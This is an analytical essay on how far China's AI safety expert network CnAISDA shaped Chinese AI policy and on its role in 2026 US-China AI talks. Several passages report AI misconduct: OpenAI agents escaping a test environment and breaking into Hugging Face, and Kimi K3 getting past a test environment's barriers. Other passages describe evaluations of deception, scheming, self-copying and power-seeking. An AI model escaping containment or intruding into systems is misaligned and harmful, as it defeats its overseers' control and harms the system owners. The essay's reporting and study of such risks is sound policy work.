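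Two of CnAISDA's named experts now have formal posts in this process. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, TC260 announced an AI safety working group on 20 March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre for evaluating information security. These posts give experts the kind of lasting position that Haas had in mind, although they share the group's leadership with the security agencies.

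At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. Four days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026, which included grading the security of AI applications, agents, chatbots that imitate people, safety guardrails and data protection. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, often with software tools. Apart from agents, little on the list was specific to frontier AI, but it did include assessing how mature an organisation's AI safety capability is. Xu Jia of Zhou's laboratory presented on that subject at CnAISDA's workshop that July.

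Finally, the ministries' own think tanks do much of the drafting. CAICT writes benchmarks, collects examples of good practice from companies and tests their models. ChinAI reports that CAICT's 2026 assessments take place in June and July, after which it issues certificates and publishes the results. A professor may have more influence by persuading CAICT than by publishing an open letter.

Law professors have had less success. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have repeatedly updated a model AI law, and a group around the China University of Political Science and Law published its own draft in 2024. In early 2026 both groups added or stressed extreme risks such as loss of control, but China still has no general AI law. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that many such academic debates seemed to have little influence on policymaking, and that the Cyberspace Administration was instead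 working through TC260's annual frameworks.

### What would count as influence

Meetings with officials are weak evidence of influence by themselves. In July 2025, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen spoke of coordinating development with safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Chinese officials often say this, so the remark does not show that Yao or Hinton changed Chen's mind.

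Four kinds of evidence would show more:

1. **An expert's own hand in the text.** The expert wrote it, chaired the committee that wrote it, or appears among its contributors.
2. **Matching wording.** An official text repeats a phrase from an earlier expert proposal. The rarer the phrase, the stronger the evidence.
3. **Timing.** The official step follows the expert proposal, and no other event explains it better.
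4. **A decision the ministries would not otherwise have made.** This is the hardest to establish, because it requires a judgement about what officials wanted before the experts spoke.

### The 2021 norms and the phrase "human control"

The experts' authorship is clearest in the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which the science ministry's committee, chaired by Xue, issued in September 2021. One of its six norms included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Regulators were then working on recommendation algorithms, and soon afterwards on deepfakes. Sheehan calls the norms the first hint that specific worries about frontier safety were entering Chinese policy, so the experts were probably not just following the regulators.

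Two years later, nearly the same sentence appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023. Sheehan reads the 2023 text as an echo of the committee's norms. Xi repeated the idea at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI should "always remain under human control", according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

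He may well be right, but the matching wording could have other explanations. Senior leaders had for years called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and seem mostly to have meant national control over the technology. A speechwriter could have moved from that slogan to the newer phrase without consulting Xue's document. ChatGPT had also come out between the two texts. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements by an American research institute concerned with AI risk, attributes the initiative to the foreign ministry, which had its own diplomatic reasons for the wording. The experts certainly influenced the 2021 norms and plausibly influenced Xi's language as well.

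### The Third Plenum and the April 2025 Politburo session

The Third Plenum's call in July 2024 for oversight of AI safety is much harder to attribute. No public record identifies an expert who worked on the sentence, which is also too general to match convincingly with an earlier proposal.

The speeches at the Shanghai conference, where Yao warned about human extinction, probably came too late to influence the clause. The conference took place less than two weeks before the plenum met, and Party drafters work on such decisions for months. Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on red lines in Beijing earlier, in March, but officials responsible for emergencies could have asked for the clause without any prompting from AI researchers. It comes directly after a clause on cybersecurity, in a passage on public safety that also covers food, drugs and biosecurity.

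In a later *People's Daily* article, a senior official from Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable. The article shows that at least one official interpreted the plenum's clause in line with the experts' concerns after the Party had adopted it.

Zheng Nanning was the named adviser for the April 2025 Politburo session. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership. Two months earlier, CnAISDA had called for early warnings about AI systems that could threaten humanity.

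The wording is too common to support that conclusion. The Third Plenum had already used "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention" for biosecurity in 2024, so the Party uses this language for many kinds of emergency. The content of Zheng's lecture is not public. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before July 2025, when he told the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April.

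A practical step followed on 22 September 2025, when TC260 released guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The guidelines fit the Politburo's call for emergency response but do not explicitly address frontier risks. If the experts had asked for preparations against a loss of control, the bureaucracy produced something more ordinary than they requested.

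### The company commitments

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among the 17 companies that made safety commitments through CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and advance research on frontier safety.

The idea came partly from abroad. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed in Paris the following February. Singer and colleagues treat CAICT's version as a success for Chinese policy entrepreneurs, who adapted an international idea into a domestic form that many more companies could accept.

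CnAISDA's members had a direct part in the next version. On 26 July 2025 the association organised a plenary session on development and safety at the Shanghai conference. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented a revised text there with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and CCID. Concordia AI counted five signatories beyond the original 17: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE.

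The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, previously about research, expanded to include preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk settings. The drafters did not define those fields and removed the earlier references to agents and robots. A new seventh commitment concerned international dialogue. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, which Concordia AI found too generic to reveal much about any one company.

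Experts clearly shaped both versions. It is less clear whether they obtained anything the industry ministry did not already want, since the ministry guides the alliance and could have arranged voluntary promises by itself. The association provided a prominent platform and probably some of the interest in foreign dialogue. It did not secure a requirement that companies publish test results or stop at a set risk threshold.

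At least one company has changed its behaviour since then. In the summer of 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, delayed the open release of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds and gave access first to selected partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. But Zhipu's language resembled that of the American developer Anthropic, which had similarly limited access to its Mythos model, so a competitor's example may have influenced the decision more than the Chinese commitments did.

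### The safety governance frameworks, 2024 to 2026

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework offers the longest series of texts to compare. The committee released version 1.0 at China's annual Cybersecurity Week on 9 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), and has published a new version every September since. Although none is mandatory, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use the latest one as a benchmark.

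In version 1.0 the drafters wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Six months earlier, the Beijing dialogue's red lines had included power-seeking and self-copying without human approval. This fairly specific resemblance, in a document from a committee that answers to China's internet censor, is good evidence that ideas from frontier safety research had reached the drafters. It is weaker evidence that Yao and his fellow signatories had brought them, because the drafters could have read about the same scenarios in many English-language papers.

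Version 2.0 gave these dangers more space. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in it, including extremists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the easier misuse of models whose weights anyone can download. The drafters added a principle of preventing loss of control and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. This time the contributors are on record in the acknowledgements, which list the country's most influential technical organisations close to government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

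After the release, the Cyberspace Administration published expert commentaries on its website. In one, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reports. Such commentaries show which experts the regulator trusts to explain a text, though those experts may not have written it.

Xi later used some of the committee's vocabulary. TC260 sorts AI risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and secondary or "derivative" ones such as effects on employment, a category it developed in version 2.0. In his July 2026 speech, Xi told officials to watch "inherent and secondary" risks. Two contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, singled out the phrase. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted its prominent place in the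 speech. Because these are technical terms with a traceable history, the match is stronger evidence of influence than a shared reference to "early warning" would be. It suggests influence through a standards committee in which many institutions take part.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that drafted it, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, and refers to the rest only as professional institutions, research institutes and companies. Neither named body belongs to CnAISDA. The association's members may still have contributed, especially since Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, but the announcement does not name any of them.

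TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It also raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what humans can predict and control. Zheng Nanning had made the same point in almost the same words 14 months earlier, and officials had reason to read his speeches because he was the scientist who had briefed the Politburo. By September 2026, however, researchers in many countries were discussing self-improving AI, so the drafters did not need Zheng to raise it.

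Much of the new material in version 3.0 concerns agents, including a long appendix on managing their risks. A simple explanation is that Chinese authorities were concerned about agents, which gave TC260 ample official reason to cover them. In early 2026 the agent software OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and the industry ministry, the cybersecurity emergency centre and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings about it. The state security ministry's guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", drew more than a million views on one social network. In May the Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued joint guidelines on agents.

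### Two benchmarks from one ministry

Two testing schemes from 2026 can be compared more closely because both come from centres under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, a CnAISDA member, released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February. It added frontier safety to the earlier tests of content and resistance to attack. The new category covers deception, loss of control, models' awareness of themselves, and misuse in dangerous fields, which is close to what CnAISDA's scientists had been asking for.

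CAICT has been slower to apply the new categories. In 2025 its published results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 dealt with agents that run on personal devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark.

In July the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began building a different benchmark. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), it will cover six dimensions (content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness) and 31 specific risks. The centre announced the project on a Monday and asked companies and experts to apply by Tuesday. It said the work was needed because existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs.

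None of the six headings is about loss of control or help with weapons, though some of the 31 risks may touch on them. There is also no sign that CnAISDA's experts helped design the scheme. The ministry ended up with two overlapping schemes five months apart, and only the one from an association member gave frontier risks their own category. Where the state has not settled on one approach, different offices can keep building their own tools, and experts have to persuade each office separately.

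### The Shanghai laboratory's and Concordia AI's risk evaluations

If experts influence policy through evidence, China's most detailed public tests for severe AI risks should matter. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI built these tests in July 2025 around two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they should strengthen the model's safeguards and control its use. If it crosses a red line, they should suspend development or release.

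The laboratory's testers applied the scheme to 18 leading models and found that none crossed a red line in any of the seven areas tested: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-copying, and collusion between systems.

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeats its tests over time and scores each model on a risk index. In an early edition, the highest score any model had reached rose within a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risk, 17 per cent for chemical risk and 50 per cent for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that risk stayed low for the American GPT and Claude model families, while it peaked early and then declined for China's DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families.

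The 2026 editions are more worrying. Concordia AI found in its first-quarter report that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may account for part of the increase, but the direction is consistent with the earlier findings.

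Officials have noticed the laboratory's work. At CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission praised Zhou's "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also develops its own models, so rivals could object if it gained such powers. Concordia AI, a consultancy outside the association, has even less formal standing.

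### Other explanations for China's shift on AI safety

Even where official texts moved toward the experts' positions, someone else may have been responsible. Economic policy best explains why the change was limited, and the experts have been most successful with proposals that place little burden on developers. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 describes innovation and development as the first priority, and most of the measures in this history are voluntary. Even CAICT, which later added loss of control to its benchmark, ranked that risk a medium-to-low priority in a 2025 report because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

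The security ministries have their own case for stronger controls. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for faster legislation and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives his reasons as political rumours, foreign espionage, leaks of sensitive data and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A minister with these worries can ask for the same monitoring system as Yao or Zeng without sharing their fear of AI that escapes human control, and he has far more power to get it.

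Foreign events created several of the openings that Kingdon's theory predicts. The British and American institutes gave Chinese experts something to copy. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, put AI safety "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda" between China and the United States, in the words of ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Its effect inside China was more uneven, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese experts and industry figures still cared mainly about American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright.

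In a related explanation, Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged behind, officials saw little urgency in the safety of the underlying models and regulated their applications instead. As the models approached the frontier, Chinese leaders gained a reason to show foreign customers and governments that China shared their concerns. On this account, the experts' arguments became more useful to the state even though they had hardly changed.

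In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of one of the British AI Security Institute's test environments. Officials could now read about loss of control in the news, including a case that involved a Chinese model.

These incidents cannot explain the 2021 norms, the 2024 framework or the 2025 principle of preventing loss of control, which all came before them. Xi had also warned about loss of control in future technologies generally at an earlier Politburo session, in January 2026, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*. The case for the experts' influence is strongest in the early period, when few others in China were raising the subject. By September 2026, ministers,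 diplomats and companies had their own reasons to raise it.

Observers who attended the same Shanghai conference in July 2026 disagreed about how much official thinking had changed. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking. Alvin Wang Graylin found regulators focused on information control and thought that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support. TC260's September framework supports Triolo's view that officials are paying more attention to safety, but it doesn't oblige any company to act, so Graylin may yet prove right about enforcement.

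The origin of the Third Plenum's clause is still unknown, as are the effect that Zheng's April 2025 lecture had on the Politburo and the route by which "human control" and recursive self-improvement entered top-level texts. Drafting records or the text of the lecture could settle these questions, but the Party rarely releases either. The ministry's July benchmark is easier to judge, at least on present evidence, because its published design shows no clear sign of influence from the association's experts. There is no serious doubt that these experts contributed to the 2021 norms and the company commitments, and in both cases they worked through a committee or a ministry think tank that existed before CnAISDA.

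## The view that China's association exists mainly for diplomacy

A less flattering reading of the same facts is that CnAISDA exists mainly for diplomacy. It is a loose network with no known secretariat, budget or testing role. It gives China a seat in talks abroad but doesn't oblige any Chinese company or ministry to do anything. If its purpose is to be present when other countries' institutes talk, a website, some eminent professors and an occasional conference are enough, so supporters of this view don't see its lack of resources as an early weakness that it will outgrow.

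Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published an early version of this argument soon after the Paris summit in February 2025, where its author had attended several side events. It described CnAISDA as "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and questioned its importance if it only brought famous institutions together. According to the newsletter, CnAISDA's main job for the time being would probably be to represent China to safety institutes abroad. It seemed unlikely to test models in the short term, since that would depend on China's complicated system of AI regulation.

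Geopolitechs also suggested a less calculated explanation. Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety, and the government may not have decided what it wanted, or may have preferred to leave things as they were. Either indecision or diplomatic calculation could have produced the body that appeared in Paris, but an undecided government might have given the association domestic work once it had made up its mind. By late 2026 China had started several domestic testing and standards schemes and had assigned them to ministry centres and a standards committee, which somewhat favours the diplomatic explanation.

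Singer and colleagues welcome the association, so what they concede about its limits is more credible than a sceptic's criticism. They describe its primary function as representing China in international conversations, and see few signs of a domestic role. They think the government backed it mostly to take part in global discussions. They write that the association gives the Party leadership "a passport to important conversations" without placing binding safety requirements on Chinese developers who are trying to catch up with American ones.

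Four months later, the same researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Many observers had expected a body that would test Chinese models, because the Third Plenum had called in 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety. The researchers concluded that CnAISDA had so far done little of substance about risks that could affect the whole world.

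### Why a point of contact might be worth having

Despite their doubts about the association, Singer and colleagues argue that "a clear docking point" for international coordination could be useful even if the association adds no new capacity. Before it existed, a foreign institute that wanted to discuss testing dangerous models had to choose among several Chinese organisations, some of them rivals for the national role. It could pick a university and then learn that a ministry's think tank did the relevant tests. A single point of contact reduces that risk, provided somebody there can bring in the right member.

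They also point out that China normally prefers to discuss global rules at the United Nations, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and many friendly governments. With CnAISDA it accepted a second venue, organised around technical institutes that Britain and the United States had invented, which was a concession even if China gave up little by making it.

At the association's launch, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, gave a stronger reason to value diplomacy. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, he said each country can handle some risks mostly by itself, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Managing extreme risks, such as loss of control over frontier AI, depends more on coordination among the few countries that have the technology. He thought a global network of safety institutes would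 be key to that coordination. If he is right, a body that only does diplomacy could still be working on the most important part of the problem.

The weak point in this defence is that countries must also be able to carry out what they agree to. Suppose two countries agree to hold back any model that gives strong help to someone building a biological weapon. Each would need a body that can detect whether a model has this ability and an authority that can stop its release. A point of contact can help negotiate the agreement, but foreign partners will want to know who would carry it out.

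### Three events in eighteen months

The launch in Paris was plainly aimed at a foreign audience. Xue Lan said the association would help implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Much of the day had little to do with safety. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory of the industry ministry, described uses of AI in farming, business and health care, and Tang Jie of Tsinghua set out five stages towards machines that think like people. The American and Canadian guests came from think tanks, campaign groups, universities and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The organisers' list of participating institutions, which may be incomplete, includes no foreign AI safety institute, although the association had introduced itself as a partner for such institutes.

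The six-point initiative that CnAISDA presented there has the same orientation. Besides the central role for the United Nations and the early warnings about catastrophic systems, it calls for joint action against disinformation, scientific agreement on red lines and more spending on safety research. It also calls for governments, companies and researchers to share more information on standards and regulation, and proposes international research networks and expert panels to assess risks worldwide. The last point is help for developing countries, including shared platforms for safety testing.

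Some of these proposals would change what happens inside a country, especially the requests for more safety research and more reliable technology. But they are addressed to governments in general, and none assigns a task to a Chinese regulator or company.

The second event, the association's three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, was closer to domestic policy. According to Concordia AI, it was the conference's first main forum or plenary explicitly devoted to safety, and CnAISDA's first major publicised activity since Paris. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Xue and the heads of CAICT and CCID. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. His institute tests models and drafts standards for the ministry, so his warning may matter more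 inside China than a professor's would.

At this plenary, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission officially confirmed the government's backing for the first time, and CAICT released the revised company commitments. The commitments come closest to a domestic product in the association's record, although CAICT ran the first version before CnAISDA existed.

The association's next well-documented event was a closed workshop in Shanghai a year later, on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people attended. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, they included members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. This was the most technical of the three meetings. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier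 models, and Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities. Participants then discussed how countries might recognise one another's standards and what role AI safety research institutions should play. The organisers announced no joint test or agreement afterwards.

| Event | Work aimed abroad | Work aimed at China | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris launch, February 2025 | Presentation to foreign experts; six proposals for international cooperation | None | Foreign |
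| Shanghai plenary, July 2025 | Speeches by leading foreign scientists; company commitment to global dialogue | Revised company commitments; official confirmation of government support | Mixed |
| Shanghai workshop, July 2026 | Exchange with delegations and embassy officials on tests and standards | Members show one another their testing methods | Mainly foreign |

The record favours the diplomatic view. All three events had a foreign audience, and only the Shanghai plenary produced a text that applies to Chinese companies. The record contains no model tests, technical standards or advice to regulators in the association's own name.

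But such a tally is bound to understate the domestic work of the people involved, because their institutions publish it under their own names. The safety assessments that ChinAI describes carry CAICT's name, and the risk evaluations carry the Shanghai laboratory's. The tally also misses anything the association did in private, which may be a fair amount, since its latest event was closed. It is better evidence of how the CnAISDA name is used than of its members' interests.

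The meetings may also have had some effect on their audiences. AI Frontiers notes that CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels in Shanghai in 2025, which discussed how countries could verify an AI agreement by technical means and how large numbers of AI agents might create new risks. Many listeners were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

### The network that China has not joined

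If CnAISDA exists to represent China in international bodies, the obvious one for it to join is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They wanted their institutes to share research, run joint tests and agree on testing methods.

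Just before the Paris launch, DigiChina wrote that China, left out of the network at the start, was positioning CnAISDA to join. Almost two years later, China is still not a member, but the network itself has changed. The United States had pledged $11 million, but $3.8 million of that was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025. Britain now coordinates the network, and "measurement" has replaced "safety" in its name.

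The change could help China, since measurement is easier to present as ordinary scientific cooperation. But it also makes CnAISDA a poorer fit for the network, which is now defined by work that CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory do every year and the association does not. Membership for one of those two would make more technical sense, but China would then have to choose between them, which the coalition's design let it avoid.

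Geopolitechs reports that some members of the Chinese delegation in Paris thought the Biden administration had used the network to standardise model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) within the West. In their view, this would create a de facto regulatory framework that excluded China. Some Chinese experts worried that China might respond with rival standards, as had happened with the internet and data.

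So far China has mostly asked for common standards from outside the network. A Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, proposed shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, and a global framework for sharing information about threats. The network is trying to build something similar. Concordia AI cautioned that the plan was issued in the conference's name and did not identify a government body to carry it out.

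Foreign institutes can also deal with individual Chinese organisations. Singer and colleagues mention that the British institute has approached some of them, and that Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red teaming. The Shanghai laboratory's testers use British evaluation software without having joined any group. Such links serve some of the network's purposes, and they did not require CnAISDA.

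### The expertise-authority gap

Membership in a network of institutes would not settle whether the association can speak for China on important matters. In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called the underlying problem the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can test AI models are not the people with power over them. Both China and the United States have this gap, in different forms.

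Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier AI into five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorisation. The largest group of US government experts in testing frontier models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Five leading developers voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but it can only make recommendations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more political influence, but they know about hackers and networks and have less experience judging how a new model will behave once people use it.

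The Department of Energy is a partial exception. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. They have the skill to run such tests and the clearance to know what a dangerous answer looks like, but their remit covers only a small part of the problem.

In China the authority is just as scattered. The Cyberspace Administration decides which AI services may reach the public, and requires security assessments from the developers of the underlying models. The industry ministry oversees technical standards, the planning commission oversees investment, and the police and intelligence ministries have their own powers over networks. None of them specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models. Those specialists work at places such as the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT, and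 cannot set national-security priorities. Asia Society thinks CnAISDA has good relations with leading Chinese developers, but sees no contact with companies' technical teams as close as CAISI has built up in the United States.

The foreign ministry represents China in international talks on AI, but it lacks the technical capacity to assess a frontier model and the rank to direct the ministries that govern AI. It depends heavily on outside experts, including Xue's institute at Tsinghua, where Fu Ying is honorary dean. Xue and Fu, two of the best-known people around CnAISDA, can therefore influence China's diplomatic positions without going through the association. According to Asia Society, however, none of the experts it names in this circle, who include Yao and Zeng Yi, has formal authority to negotiate.

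An earlier attempt at official talks illustrates the problem. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, while the National Security Council and a State Department envoy led the American side. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

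Asia Society blames the channel's staffing, since both sides had sent generalists instead of involving institutions with technical skill and authority over models. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of staffing is hard to separate from that of politics. The incoming Trump administration cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and it might have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

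### An agency on one side and a network on the other

Even with goodwill, CAISI and CnAISDA would be awkward partners. CAISI is an office of the Commerce Department with a director, employees and agreements with companies. If it proposed to CnAISDA running the same test on two models, whoever replied would have to be able to commit a laboratory's time, obtain the model and perhaps clear the results with a ministry. The association has no public official with that power. Its members could each agree for themselves, but a foreign partner would still not know whether China had agreed.

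Asia Society expects that official talks could force China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA members with real powers, and would welcome that. Chinese leaders would have to give up some of the flexibility they gained by not favouring one member over the others. There is a precedent for giving association experts official posts. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai now help lead the standards committee's working group on AI safety, but that group writes standards and does not deal with foreign governments.

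Politics adds to the mismatch. CAISI evaluates both Chinese and American models, and Asia Society notes that CAISI's findings can become part of the rivalry between the two countries, so Chinese officials may hesitate to treat it as a neutral technical partner. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing does not forbid conversation, but American researchers may reasonably be unsure when discussing testing methods counts as a technology transfer.

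The two sides can also misread each other. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety properly without access to it, which officials in Washington can easily hear as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. And the more closely American developers work with their government's testers, the more they look to officials in Beijing like part of the national-security state.

According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by July 2026. The workshop in Shanghai that month included members of an American delegation, but the organisers did not say whether any of them worked for the government. So the United States has made little official use of the association as a point of contact. Some of the reasons lie in Washington, and most of those would also have applied to a Chinese body with a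 large staff and a director.

### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI in 2026, and these talks are the best test of CnAISDA's diplomatic role. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the US had issued no matching statement by July, when Asia Society described the plans.

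Relations did not improve over the summer. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of running malicious distillation campaigns. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the output of someone else's. China called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

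Both men lead their countries' trade negotiations, and China treated AI as part of those negotiations. The official Xinhua account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence after several lines on trade. Wallstreetcn reported that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and said that follow-up would take place under the same mechanism. Diplomats led the talks in 2024 and economic officials led them in 2026, and no body with expertise in testing models was in charge in either year.

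Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), expected little progress at the leaders' next summit but urged the two sides to start building channels they would need later. After Xi's three-day visit to Washington, both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

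Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, had told Lim and Kok that such a system might work between rivals because neither side needs to trust the other first. They only have to accept that both are vulnerable, and then name contacts, sort incidents by type and agree on emergency procedures. But Lim and Kok point to the poor record of earlier direct lines. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

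Many of the details Sun listed were still missing in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on the 10th that the next talks should include exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the plans had not listed that item. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what the other side should do after receiving an alert.

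Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, though Bessent's version applied to "major" military actions and he described no way to check compliance. China's foreign ministry had announced another exchange under the AI dialogue for November, but Bessent's account of Shenzhen does not describe a separate session of experts. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

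### Whether the association's experts took part

No public account of these talks says that a CnAISDA expert attended. Xinhua named He, Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as participants in the New York talks, but neither government published a full list of its delegation. Asia Society had suggested that whether Zeng Yi joined the Chinese team would indicate how Beijing would approach the dialogue, and the public accounts do not mention him. Sun commented to the press as an outside analyst.

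This is weak evidence that Yao and Xue were not involved, because official summaries of such meetings usually name only the most senior people, and a vice premier's staff could have consulted either of them beforehand without telling anyone. It is better evidence of the association's standing. When the United States and China set up their official channel on AI, China put it under a vice premier and the trade mechanism, and did not publicly give CnAISDA a role.

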